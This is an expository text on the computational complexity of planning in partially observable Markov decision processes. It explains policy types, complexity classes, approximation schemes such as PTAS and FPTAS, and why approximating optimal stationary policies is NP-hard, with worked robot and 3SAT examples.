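# Approximation schemes and additive approximation for intractable planning problems

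## Planning problems, policies and complexity classes

A planning problem asks for a rule for choosing actions that earns as much as possible in a system whose behaviour is partly random. For many such problems, nobody knows a fast algorithm that always finds the best rule, so researchers look for fast approximation algorithms, which guarantee that the result falls short of the best by no more than a certain amount. This limit may be a fraction of the best result or a fixed amount, and in an approximation scheme the user chooses how small it is. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, showed that for several common planning models no fast algorithm can give even a loose guarantee unless a widely held conjecture of complexity theory is false. Their argument requires some background on the planning model they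 used and on the terms for describing how difficult problems are.

### The model

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a tuple M = (S, s₀, A, O, t, o, r), where S is a finite set of states, s₀ is the initial state, A is a finite set of actions and O is a finite set of observations. The transition function t gives the probability t(s, a, s′) that action a takes the system from state s to state s′. The observation function o gives the observation o(s) that the planner receives in state s. The reward function r gives the reward r(s, a), possibly negative, that the planner receives for taking action a in state s.

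Several states may share an observation, in which case the planner cannot tell them apart. Some textbooks make the observation random, but Lusena and colleagues note that one can rewrite such a model with deterministic observations and only a polynomial increase in size.

The model is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) if every state has its own observation, because the planner then always knows the state. If all states share a single observation, the planner learns nothing while acting, and the model is an unobservable MDP.

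A small example is a robot that services two doors, starting at the front door. Whatever it does there, it next enters a green corridor or a red corridor, each with probability 1/2. The green corridor leads back to the front door, and the red one leads to the back door. The back door leads only to the red corridor. At either door, the robot can turn its key left or right. Turning left at the front door earns a reward of 1, turning right at the back door earns 2, and nothing else earns a reward. The robot can tell the corridors apart but not the doors, so it has three possible observations for the four states.

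### Policies, rewards and value

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and policies differ in what they may take into account:

- A stationary policy maps each observation to an action (O → A).
- A time-dependent policy maps each pair of observation and time step to an action (O × ℕ → A).
- A history-dependent policy maps each finite sequence of observations to an action (O* → A).

A policy's performance is its expected reward. Lusena and colleagues let a finite-horizon process run for as many steps as it has states, so the robot gets four steps, numbered 0 to 3. It is at the front door at step 0, and at step 2 it is at the front or the back door with equal probability.

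Under a stationary policy, the robot has to turn the key the same way at both doors, because they look alike. Always turning left earns 1 + ½ · 1 = 1.5, and always turning right earns only ½ · 2 = 1. A time-dependent policy can turn left on the first visit and right on the second, which earns 1 + ½ · 2 = 2. A history-dependent policy can also use the colour of the corridor, which identifies the door the robot has reached, and so earns 1 + ½ · 1 + ½ · 2 = 2.5. A stationary policy would also earn 2.5 if the robot could see its state directly. Without any informative observations, the robot could earn at most 2, because its actions could depend only on the time step.

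Three criteria for adding up rewards are in common use. Write rᵢ for the expected reward at step i.

- The finite-horizon total is r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁ for a horizon of n steps.
- The discounted total is the infinite sum r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …, with a discount factor β between 0 and 1 that makes early rewards count for more.
- The average is the limit of (r₀ + … + rₙ₋₁)/n as n grows.

The best policy can depend on the criterion. Over four steps, the robot's best stationary policy is to turn left. In the long run, though, the robot ends up shuttling between the red corridor and the back door, where always turning right earns 2 on every second step, so it averages 1 per step while always turning left averages 0. With discounting, left is better when β is below 1/√2 (about 0.71) and right is better when β is above it.

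The value of a POMDP, for a chosen criterion and policy type, is the best performance of any policy of that type. The robot thus has a stationary value of 1.5 and a history-dependent value of 2.5 over the same four steps. The policy existence problem is to decide whether the value is greater than 0.

Computing the value is a different task from finding a policy that attains it. Finding the best policy and evaluating it gives the value. Conversely, a fast method for computing the exact stationary value would also yield a policy. The procedure takes each observation in turn, tries fixing different actions for it, recomputes the value each time, and keeps the first action that does not lower the value. Even a fast method for the policy existence problem would give the value, if negative rewards are allowed. Adding a new initial state in which every action gives reward −K produces a process whose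 value is positive exactly when the original value is above K. A binary search over K then finds the original value.

A history-dependent policy may be too long to write down. With two observations and a horizon of 50 steps, a stationary policy has 2 entries and a time-dependent policy has 100, but a history-dependent policy needs an entry for every possible observation sequence, which is more than two quadrillion entries. No polynomial-time algorithm can print such a table, so for history-dependent policies Lusena and colleagues ask only for the value, not the policy itself.

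### Complexity classes and reductions

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by the time or memory that an algorithm needs as the input grows. An optimisation problem can be turned into a yes-or-no problem by asking whether any policy earns at least some threshold K. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues point out in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the optimum is at least as hard as answering this question.

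- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length.
- NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, at most 2 to the power of a polynomial in the input's length.

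Each class contains the one before it. An algorithm can try all short proofs one after another, reusing the same memory, so PSPACE contains NP. A machine with polynomial memory has only exponentially many configurations, so EXP contains PSPACE. P and EXP provably differ, so at least one of the containments between them is strict, but nobody has proved which.

To compare two problems, theorists use reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Any fast algorithm for B then gives a fast algorithm for A. Problem B is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* if B also belongs to the class itself. (For hardness within P the translation may use only logarithmic memory, since a polynomial-time translation could simply solve the problem on the way.)

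The usual starting point for NP is the problem 3SAT. An instance is a formula such as

(x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃),

a series of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables by "or". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Here x₁ = true and x₂ = false will do, whatever x₃ is. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ assignments, but checking any one of them takes a single pass. 3SAT is NP-complete. Its counterpart for PSPACE is QSAT, in which two players set the variables in turn and the question is whether the first player can make the formula true against every reply.

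Littman in 1994, and later Mundhenk and co-workers, reduced 3SAT to the stationary policy existence problem, and Lusena and colleagues sketch the construction. The POMDP has one state for each appearance of a variable in a clause, plus a winning and a losing end state. In each state the planner observes only the variable, not the clause, and chooses "true" or "false". If the choice satisfies the clause, the process moves to the start of the next clause. If not, it moves to the next variable in the same clause, and after a third failure it enters the losing state with reward 0. Once all clauses are satisfied, the process enters the winning state with reward 1.

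In the formula above, a policy that answers "true" to x₁ and "false" to x₂ satisfies the first clause immediately. In the second clause, ¬x₁ fails, so the process moves on to x₂, where ¬x₂ succeeds and the planner receives a reward of 1. A stationary policy must give the same answer whenever it observes the same variable, so it corresponds to a consistent assignment. The POMDP therefore has value 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it is not. Membership in NP is easier to show, because the policy itself is the proof of a "yes" answer and one can compute its performance in polynomial time.

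### How hard exact planning is

Most of the exact results come from *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) and *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2000). The second paper covers the combinations of observability, policy type and representation. The table gives the complexity of the policy existence problem when the input lists all states explicitly and any finite horizon is no longer than the number of states.

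| Model | Policy type | Rewards | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | time-dependent (finite horizon) or stationary (infinite horizon) | unrestricted | P-complete |
| POMDP | stationary | non-negative or unrestricted | NP-complete |
| POMDP or unobservable MDP | time-dependent | unrestricted | NP-complete |
| POMDP | history-dependent | unrestricted | PSPACE-complete |
| POMDP | time- or history-dependent | non-negative | NL-complete (inside P) |

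MDPs are easy because dynamic programming works on them. Let vₙ(s) be the most that a planner can earn from state s with n steps left. Then v₀(s) = 0 and

vₙ(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ t(s, a, s′) · vₙ₋₁(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all next states s′. Each round of this recurrence, known as value iteration, takes one pass through the tables, and the number of rounds is the horizon. Over an infinite horizon, linear programming does the job in polynomial time. P-completeness adds only that highly parallel computers are unlikely to speed the work up by much.

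The condition "no longer than the number of states" matters because a horizon of one million takes only 20 binary digits to write down, yet value iteration needs a million rounds to handle it. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) proved in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* that choosing an optimal first action is EXP-complete when the input gives the horizon in binary, which settled a question open since the 1987 paper.

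With partial observations, the recurrence no longer applies because the planner does not know which state s it is in. Replacing states with beliefs (probability distributions over the states) fixes this, but the number of reachable beliefs can be exponential in the horizon. An algorithm can still explore the tree of observation sequences one branch at a time in polynomial memory, so the history-dependent problem is in PSPACE. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, most likely, no amount of advance computation would let a planner carry out an optimal policy efficiently step by step.

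The last row of the table looks different from the others because, when no reward is negative, a policy has positive performance whenever it has any chance of reaching an action with positive reward. A policy that can count steps can follow any path through the states, so the problem is only to decide whether some path leads to such an action. A stationary policy cannot always follow such a path, because the path may require different actions under the same observation, and its problem remains NP-complete.

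All the policies so far are deterministic. In *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012) studied policies that choose actions at random. A randomised stationary policy can yield considerably more reward than any deterministic one, but finding the best one is also NP-hard. The decision problem is in PSPACE, and proving that it is in NP would resolve long-standing open questions about comparing sums of square roots.

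### Flat and succinct descriptions

"Polynomial" means polynomial in the length of the input, so a problem's complexity depends on its representation. A flat representation lists everything in tables. With n states, at most n actions and numbers of at most n bits, the transition tables take about n⁴ bits.

A succinct representation describes the states indirectly. Lusena and colleagues use the two-phase temporal Bayes net, in which a state is a list of values of features, or *fluents*, such as "the door is locked" or "the battery is full". For each action and each fluent, the net specifies how the fluent's next value depends on other fluents. Thirty two-valued fluents give 2³⁰ states, more than a billion, while the description may fit on a few pages. Value iteration on such an MDP still takes time polynomial in the number of states, but that number is exponential in the length of the input.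 Even approximation within a fixed amount is EXP-hard for MDPs in this form.

### The status of P versus NP

Whether P equals NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ (Basu and Sabin, *AI's assault on the impossible*, 2026). Aaronson put his confidence that they differ at 96% (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables, and raised it by a point after both companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The refutation removes the support for lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis,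 but it does not put 3SAT in P or change what NP-hardness means.

A proof that a planning problem is NP-hard therefore rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP, and a proof that it is PSPACE-hard does so only if P ≠ PSPACE. P = PSPACE would imply P = NP, so a proof of P ≠ NP would make both kinds of result unconditional. If P = NP, optimal stationary policies could be computed in polynomial time, but the history-dependent problem might still have no polynomial-time algorithm. EXP-hardness rules out such an algorithm without any assumption, because P and EXP are known to differ. All of these results concern the worst case, and Lusena and colleagues expect that on many individual POMDPs a fast algorithm will come close to the optimum.

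## Relative error: ε-approximation, PTAS and FPTAS

A relative guarantee limits a policy's shortfall to a fraction of the value. Take a polynomial-time algorithm that computes a policy for every POMDP, and fix a number ε with 0 ≤ ε < 1. Lusena and colleagues call the algorithm an ε-approximation if, on every input,

|value − performance| / value ≤ ε.

No policy performs better than the value, so for non-negative rewards the condition becomes

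performance ≥ (1 − ε) × value.

With ε = 0.1, the policy always earns at least 90% of the best possible reward. The robot in the previous section earns 1 if it always turns its key right, while its best stationary policy earns 1.5, so always turning right has a relative error of one third. The definition excludes ε = 1 because a policy that earns nothing would then qualify. An algorithm that outputs only a number is an ε-approximation of the value if the number always lies between (1 − ε) times the value and the value itself.

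Many planning problems ask for the lowest cost instead of the highest reward. The guarantee is then

cost ≤ (1 + ε) × lowest possible cost,

and ε may be larger than 1. Marx (2005), in *Parameterized complexity and approximation algorithms*, puts rewards and costs on one scale, the performance ratio. It is the optimum divided by the result for rewards and the result divided by the optimum for costs, so it is never below 1. A policy that earns 90% of the value has a ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

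### Zero, negative and shifted values

If the optimal value is 0, the quotient is undefined, and only an optimal policy satisfies the inequality without the quotient. If the optimal value is −10 and ε = 0.1, the inequality requires a performance of at least −9, which no policy can reach. When all rewards are zero or negative, one can treat them as costs. The lowest cost in this example is then 10, and a policy that costs 11 is within the error bound.

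Relative error is harder to use when rewards can be positive or negative, because large gains and losses can cancel. Suppose the best policy gains 1,000 and loses 999, while another gains 1,000 and loses 1,000. The policies are nearly alike, but their performances are 1 and 0, so the second fails the test for every ε below 1. Lusena and colleagues therefore concentrate on non-negative rewards. In classical planning, where actions have costs and their effects are not random, *Cost-Optimal Planning, Delete Relaxation, Approximability, and Heuristics* (Bäckström, Jonsson and Ordyniak, 2021) allows only positive costs, since zero and negative ones "often cause anomalies".

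An obvious remedy is to add a constant c to every reward until none is negative. Over n steps this raises the performance of every policy by cn, so the best policy stays the best. The guarantee changes, though. An ε-approximation of the shifted problem ensures

performance + cn ≥ (1 − ε)(value + cn),

which in the original rewards means only

performance ≥ (1 − ε) × value − εcn.

If every reward in the robot example goes up by 10, the best stationary policy earns 41.5 over four steps and always turning right earns 41. The relative error of turning right falls from 33% to 1.2%, although the robot behaves as before. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant does not change the relative error, but it does change an error measured as a fixed amount (a k-additive error).

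Turning costs into rewards causes the same problem. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that touches every edge of a graph, and the vertices outside it form an independent set, in which no two vertices share an edge. The smallest cover therefore leaves the largest independent set. Marx notes that a simple algorithm finds a cover at most twice the smallest size. In a graph of 100 vertices joined in 50 separate pairs, the smallest cover has 50 vertices. A cover of all 100 meets the guarantee but leaves an independent set of size 0, where 50 was possible. Panigrahi and Xiao (2015) point out in *Lecture 16* that, for the independent set problem, even a factor that grows as some power of the number of vertices is hard to achieve.

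### Approximation schemes

An ε-approximation has one fixed error. An approximation scheme takes ε as a second input, so the user can ask for any error above 0 and pays for accuracy in running time. With n for the length of the input, the common types are:

- A polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) runs in time polynomial in n for each fixed ε. The exponent may depend on ε, as in n^(1/ε).
- An efficient PTAS (EPTAS) runs in time f(1/ε) · n^c, where f may be any computable function but the exponent c is the same for every ε.
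- A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) runs in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε.

Every FPTAS is an EPTAS, and every EPTAS is a PTAS.

Shachnai and Tamir (2005), in *Polynomial Time Approximation Schemes*, describe an early scheme by Graham for dividing jobs among identical machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. With two machines, the scheme tries all 2^k divisions of the k longest jobs to find the best schedule for them. It then takes the remaining jobs in order of decreasing length and gives each to the machine that is free first.

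If the last job to finish is one of the k longest, the schedule is optimal. Otherwise, both machines were busy until that last job started, so the finishing time is at most half the total work plus half the length of that job. Half the total work is no more than the optimum. The last job is no longer than the (k + 1)-th longest, and any schedule must put at least 1 + ⌊k/2⌋ of the k + 1 longest jobs on one machine. Its length is therefore at most the optimum divided by 1 + ⌊k/2⌋, and

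finishing time ≤ optimum × (1 + 1/(2 + 2⌊k/2⌋)).

An error of 10% requires k = 8 and 256 trial schedules. An error of 1% requires k = 98 and about 3 × 10²⁹ trial schedules. The number of trial schedules depends on ε but not on the number of jobs, so the scheme is an EPTAS.

The table gives the number of steps for one typical running time of each type, with n = 100.

| Running time | Type | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
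|---|---|---|---|
| n^(1/ε) | PTAS | 10²⁰ | 10²⁰⁰ |
| 2^(1/ε) · n | EPTAS | 102,400 | about 1.3 × 10³² |
| n/ε | FPTAS | 1,000 | 10,000 |

A computer that performs a billion steps per second needs about 3,000 years for 10²⁰ steps and a tenth of a millisecond for 102,400. At an error of 1%, only the FPTAS is usable. The EPTAS still scales better than the PTAS as inputs grow. At ε = 0.1, doubling n doubles the running time of the EPTAS but multiplies that of the PTAS by 1,024.

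Published schemes can be far slower than n^(1/ε). Marx reproduces a list of running times for an error of 20%, in which the first PTAS for the travelling salesman problem in the plane runs in time of order n^15,000 and one for packing several knapsacks in n^9,375,000. Such algorithms are impractical, but they prove that any fixed error above 0 can be achieved in polynomial time, and better versions sometimes follow. Arora, who found the travelling salesman scheme, had turned it into an EPTAS by the time the journal version appeared.

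### From exact solutions to no constant factor

If P ≠ NP, optimisation problems differ widely in how close a polynomial-time algorithm can come to the optimum.

| Best possible guarantee | Example |
|---|---|
| exact solution | the best policy for an MDP in flat representation |
| FPTAS | the knapsack problem |
| PTAS but no FPTAS | the largest set of non-overlapping disks among given disks of equal size |
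| constant factor but no PTAS | the shortest round trip when no detour is shorter than the direct route |
| no constant factor | the shortest round trip with arbitrary distances; the best stationary policy for a POMDP |

When no detour is shorter than the direct route, Christofides' algorithm finds a round trip through all the cities that is at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Researchers usually rule out a PTAS for such a problem by showing that it is APX-hard. APX is the class of problems with a constant-factor approximation, and a PTAS for any APX-hard problem would yield one for every problem in APX. By the PCP theorem, this would imply P = NP. Sometimes the exact limit is known. In a 3SAT formula whose clauses each have three different variables, a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, because only one of the eight settings of a clause's variables makes it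 false. Håstad proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 7/8 of the optimum by any constant margin unless P = NP.

An approximation ratio can make a problem look harder to approximate than it is when the optimum is small. In bin packing, which asks for the fewest bins that hold a set of items, deciding whether two bins suffice is already NP-hard. Any algorithm with a ratio below 3/2 would decide this, because it would have to use two bins whenever two suffice. This obstacle disappears when the optimum is large, and an *asymptotic* PTAS achieves (1 + ε) × optimum + 1.

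A problem with no constant-factor approximation may still have one whose factor grows with the input size. *Approximation Properties of Planning Benchmarks*, by Helmert, Mattmüller and Röger, classifies the propositional planning domains of the first four International Planning Competitions into PO (exactly solvable in polynomial time), APX, poly-APX (a factor polynomial in the input size) and NPO, which contains the other three.

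### Ruling out an FPTAS

The standard argument against an FPTAS uses the gaps between whole numbers. Suppose that every solution of a maximisation problem has an integer value and that the optimum is never more than q(n), for some polynomial q. Run an FPTAS with ε = 1/(q(n) + 1). The result is at least

(1 − ε) × optimum = optimum − optimum/(q(n) + 1) > optimum − 1.

The solution's value is an integer greater than optimum − 1 and no larger than the optimum, so it equals the optimum. The running time is polynomial in n and in 1/ε = q(n) + 1, and therefore polynomial in n alone. The FPTAS thus solves the problem exactly in polynomial time, so if the problem is NP-hard, P = NP. Panigrahi and Xiao credit the result to Garey and Johnson (1978) and set ε to 1 over the bound itself, which works if the optimum is strictly below the bound.

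In the disk problem from the table, the optimum for 100 disks is at most 100, so ε = 1/101 is small enough to guarantee an exact answer. If the optimum is 40, for example, the scheme must return more than 39.6, which can only be 40. An FPTAS would find this optimum in polynomial time, so the disk problem, which is NP-hard, has no FPTAS unless P = NP. The same argument does not rule out its PTAS, because at ε = 1/(n + 1) a running time of n^(1/ε) becomes n^(n+1), which is not polynomial.

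The argument also applies to POMDPs. If transitions are deterministic and every reward is 0 or 1, the performance of a policy over n steps is an integer between 0 and n. The reduction from 3SAT in the previous section produces exactly such POMDPs, so finding the best stationary policy has no FPTAS unless P = NP. (Lusena and colleagues exclude far weaker guarantees by enlarging the gap between the possible values.)

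For the same reason, researchers don't look for schemes whose running time is polynomial in log(1/ε), the number of digits of accuracy. With ε = 2⁻ⁿ, such a scheme would still run in polynomial time and would find integer optima of almost n binary digits exactly.

A similar choice of ε gives evidence against an EPTAS. With ε = 1/(2k), an EPTAS can decide whether an integer optimum is at least k in time f(2k) · n^c. This makes the problem *fixed-parameter tractable* (FPT), meaning that the exponent of n does not depend on k. W[1]-hard problems, such as finding k disks that do not overlap, are not FPT unless the classes FPT and W[1] are equal, which most researchers consider unlikely. The PTAS for disks therefore probably cannot be improved to an EPTAS.

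Marx also gave lower bounds on the exponents of some schemes, but these depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which has since been refuted, so they are no longer supported. One of the two refutations, Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), has a proof formalised in Lean, a proof-checking language. The refutations do not necessarily lead to faster schemes. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The conjecture FPT ≠ W[1] is still open, and Siam's *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (November 2026) used W[1]-hardness to show the limits of a new algorithm.

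### Strong NP-hardness

Some problems are hard only because their inputs contain very large numbers. An algorithm runs in *pseudo-polynomial* time if its running time is polynomial in the length of the input and the magnitude of the numbers in it. Equivalently, it would run in polynomial time if every number in the input were written in unary, as a row of that many strokes. Value iteration runs in pseudo-polynomial time when the horizon is written in binary, as does a knapsack algorithm that takes about n²V steps for n items worth at most V each.

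A problem is *strongly NP-hard* if it remains NP-hard when all numbers are written in unary. Such a problem has no pseudo-polynomial algorithm unless P = NP. According to Panigrahi and Xiao, most known NP-hard problems, including 3SAT and bin packing, are strongly NP-hard.

Suppose the objective is an integer and the optimum is at most B, where B is polynomial in the length of the input written in unary. An FPTAS with ε = 1/(B + 1) then finds the optimum in time polynomial in that length, so it is a pseudo-polynomial algorithm. Hence a strongly NP-hard problem that meets these conditions has no FPTAS unless P = NP.

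A problem with a pseudo-polynomial algorithm need not have an FPTAS. The knapsack problem with two capacity limits, say on weight and volume, has a pseudo-polynomial algorithm, but it is NP-hard even when every item is worth 1. In that case the optimum is at most the number of items, so the integer argument rules out an FPTAS.

The condition that the objective be an integer is also essential. Wojtczak (2018), in *On Strong NP-Completeness of Rational Problems*, proved that the knapsack problem becomes strongly NP-complete when weights and profits may be fractions, but still has an FPTAS. Multiplying by a common denominator turns the fractions into integers, but that denominator can be enormous. If the denominators are the first ten primes, for example, writing them in unary takes only 129 symbols, but their least common multiple is 6,469,693,230. Two selections of items can therefore differ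 in profit by a tiny fraction, and an FPTAS need not distinguish between them.

Expected rewards are fractions too. If a process takes a random branch with probability 1/2 at each of 50 steps, the expected rewards of two policies can differ by 2⁻⁵⁰, less than a quadrillionth. For a planning problem that is hard because of its random transitions, strong NP-hardness alone therefore does not rule out an FPTAS. One also has to show that the relevant values are far enough apart.

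### Guarantees and heuristics

Planning researchers also use the word "approximation" for methods without such a guarantee. Bäckström and colleagues insist on the strict meaning, which requires the result to be within the stated factor of the optimum on every input. Several well-known methods for POMDPs do not meet this standard.

Grid methods compute values for a finite set of beliefs and interpolate between them. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that one can often treat the grid points as the states of an ordinary MDP and solve it in time polynomial in the number of grid points. That number may be huge, since for 100 states, a regular grid whose probabilities are multiples of 1/10 has more than 42 trillion points. A coarser grid is faster but gives no advance bound on the error.

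Interpolation gives an upper bound on the optimal value, as *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) explains for one such method. If the bound for a particular POMDP is 100 and some policy earns 90, that policy is within 10% of the optimum. This guarantee covers one answer and is known only after the computation, whereas an ε-approximation algorithm has a guaranteed error bound for every input before it runs.

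The "most likely state" heuristic chooses an action as if the system were certain to be in its most probable state. It is fast, but its relative error can be arbitrarily close to 1. Suppose the system is in state A with probability 0.6 and in state B with probability 0.4. One action earns 1 in A and nothing in B, while another earns 100 in B and nothing in A. The heuristic chooses the first action, which has an expected reward of 0.6, although the second has an expected reward of 40. The relative error approaches 1 as the reward of 100 is increased.

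By contrast, stopping value iteration early guarantees the quality of the result but not a short running time. With rewards between 0 and R and a discount factor β, the rewards after the first n steps contribute at most βⁿR/(1 − β) in total. For β = 0.95 and R = 1, 104 rounds bring the computed value within 0.1 of the optimum. This bounds the error by a fixed amount, not by a fraction of the optimum. In an MDP each round is quick, so the whole computation is too. In a POMDP the exact algorithms work with functions on the space of beliefs, and a round can take exponential time in the worst case.

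## Why a policy of positive value answers the decision problem

An ε-approximation algorithm must meet its guarantee on every input, including POMDPs in which most policies earn no reward. On those inputs, even a very weak guarantee requires the algorithm to find one of the few policies that earn any reward, if one exists. The algorithm therefore solves the policy existence problem, so if that problem is NP-hard, approximation is too.

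### The argument

Let A be an ε-approximation for some ε below 1, and let M be a POMDP. The argument has three premises:

1. If the value of M is positive, A returns a policy of positive performance. The guarantee is at least (1 − ε) times the value, and both factors are positive.
2. If the value of M is zero or negative, no policy of the allowed type has positive performance, because the value is the best performance of any such policy.
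3. An algorithm can compute the performance of the returned policy in polynomial time.

To solve the policy existence problem for M, one runs A, evaluates the policy it returns, and answers "yes" exactly when the policy's performance is positive. These steps take polynomial time, so if the policy existence problem is NP-hard, an ε-approximation can exist only if P = NP.

The argument works for every ε below 1, so guaranteeing one millionth of the value would be as hard as guaranteeing 90%. When the value is zero or negative, A may return any policy or fail to finish within its time limit, and the answer is "no" in either case. The argument isn't specific to POMDPs, and it also applies to classical planning when it is hard to decide whether any plan reaches the goal.

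Evaluating a stationary policy π is straightforward, because once the policy is fixed only the random transitions remain. Let pᵢ(s) be the probability that the process is in state s at step i. Then

pᵢ₊₁(s′) = Σ pᵢ(s) · t(s, π(o(s)), s′),

where the sum runs over all states s. The performance is the sum of pᵢ(s) · r(s, π(o(s))) over all states and steps. With n states and n steps, this takes about n³ multiplications. If the transition probabilities have at most n binary digits, the numbers grow by at most n digits per step, so their length stays polynomial. For an infinite horizon with discounting, one solves a system of linear equations instead.

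### The 3SAT reduction on a small formula

The reduction from 3SAT sketched earlier makes the stationary policy existence problem NP-hard even without negative rewards. Consider the formula

(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃).

The formula contains nine literals (variables or negated variables). The POMDP has one state for each literal, plus the end states "win" and "lose". State 2b, for example, stands for the second literal of the second clause. The process starts in state 1a.

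| State | Literal | Observation | Next state after "true" | Next state after "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | x₁ | x₁ | 2a | 1b |
| 1b | x₂ | x₂ | 2a | 1c |
| 1c | x₃ | x₃ | 2a | lose |
| 2a | ¬x₁ | x₁ | 2b | 3a |
| 2b | x₂ | x₂ | 3a | 2c |
| 2c | ¬x₃ | x₃ | lose | 3a |
| 3a | ¬x₁ | x₁ | 3b | win |
| 3b | ¬x₂ | x₂ | 3c | win |
| 3c | x₃ | x₃ | win | lose |

Moving into "win" earns 1 and nothing else earns a reward. The process never leaves an end state.

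A stationary policy gives one answer for each of the three variables, so there are eight policies. If the policy always answers "true", the process goes through 1a, 2a, 2b, 3a, 3b and 3c and wins. If it answers "false" to x₂ and "true" to the other two, the process goes through 1a, 2a, 2b and 2c and then loses, because this assignment makes the second clause false. Five policies earn 1 and three earn 0.

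As before, a stationary policy has positive value exactly when its answers satisfy the whole formula. With m clauses, the POMDP has 3m + 2 states and every run reaches an end state within 3m steps, so the horizon is long enough for every run to finish.

Suppose an algorithm guarantees 10% of the stationary value (ε = 0.9). If the formula is satisfiable, the value is 1 and the returned policy must earn at least 0.1. Since every policy earns either 0 or 1, it must earn 1, and its answers are a satisfying assignment. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the returned policy earns 0. For example, the formula with all eight possible clauses over x₁, x₂ and x₃ is unsatisfiable because each assignment makes exactly one of them false.

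### When every policy earns something

In this construction the value is 0 whenever the formula is unsatisfiable, and relative error is undefined at 0. It might also seem that the difficulty lies only in telling zero from non-zero, and would disappear if every policy earned a reward. Lusena and colleagues rule this out by changing two rewards. Entering "lose" now earns 1 and entering "win" earns

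⌈2/(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

For ε = 0.9, the winning reward is 20. If the formula is satisfiable, the optimal value is 20, so the algorithm must return a policy that earns at least 0.1 × 20 = 2. A losing policy earns only 1, so the returned policy must win. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every policy earns 1. Evaluating the returned policy therefore shows whether the formula is satisfiable. The same argument works for ε = 0.99 with a winning reward of 200, and for ε = 0.999 with a reward of 2,000.

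An algorithm that outputs only an ε-approximation of the value, without a policy, would also decide satisfiability. Its output would be at least 2 for a satisfiable formula and at most 1 for an unsatisfiable one. Even if the output could exceed the true value by a fraction ε, it would stay below 2 in the unsatisfiable case. The factor of 2 in the reward allows for errors in both directions, whereas for policies any winning reward above 1/(1 − ε) would be enough.

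The problem remains hard even if the guarantee may weaken as the input grows. Rewards can have as many binary digits as there are states, so the winning reward in a POMDP with n states can be 2ⁿ⁻¹. Every policy then earns at least a fraction 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of the optimal value. Any algorithm that guarantees a larger fraction would solve 3SAT, so if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more on these POMDPs than an arbitrary policy achieves.

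Lusena and colleagues state that, for any ε below 1, the best stationary policy has an ε-approximation if and only if P = NP. The "if" direction holds because the policy existence problem is in NP, so if P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could find even an optimal stationary policy.

### Policies that are better than average

A weaker goal is to find a stationary policy that performs at least as well as the average of all stationary policies. Lusena and colleagues show that a polynomial-time algorithm for this task also exists only if P = NP.

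The proof uses the same POMDPs. In the example with rewards 0 and 1, five of the eight policies win, so the average is 0.625 and only a winning policy reaches it. If a formula with 50 variables has a single satisfying assignment, the average is only 2⁻⁵⁰, but a policy that earns 0 still falls below it. A policy that reaches the average therefore wins whenever any policy does.

This depends on the all-or-nothing reward. If the aim is only to satisfy many clauses, beating the average is easy. An algorithm can set the variables one at a time, choosing the value that leaves the higher average number of satisfied clauses, which is easy to compute clause by clause. In the POMDP, the average is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the entire formula, so the same procedure would have to count satisfying assignments.

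The result also concerns a guarantee for the policy that the algorithm returns. Choosing a stationary policy uniformly at random achieves the average policy value in expectation and takes almost no time, but with 50 variables and one satisfying assignment, the chosen policy has less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of winning.

### Positive and negative rewards

When rewards can be negative, a fast ε-approximation can be used to compute the exact value. It solves the policy existence problem, and any fast method for that problem also gives the exact value through the extra initial state with reward −K and the binary search over K described earlier. Guaranteeing even 1% of the optimal value is therefore as hard as solving the problem exactly, up to a polynomial factor in running time.

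In the example of the robot with two doors, the best stationary policy always turns the key left and earns 1.5, while always turning it right earns 1. Suppose the robot must first pass through a new state, with its own observation, where every action has reward −1.2. The horizon grows from four steps to five, so the robot still has four steps at the doors and corridors. Always turning left now earns 0.3, and always turning right earns −0.2. Any ε-approximation with ε below 1 must therefore choose left, although turning right originally earned only a third less.

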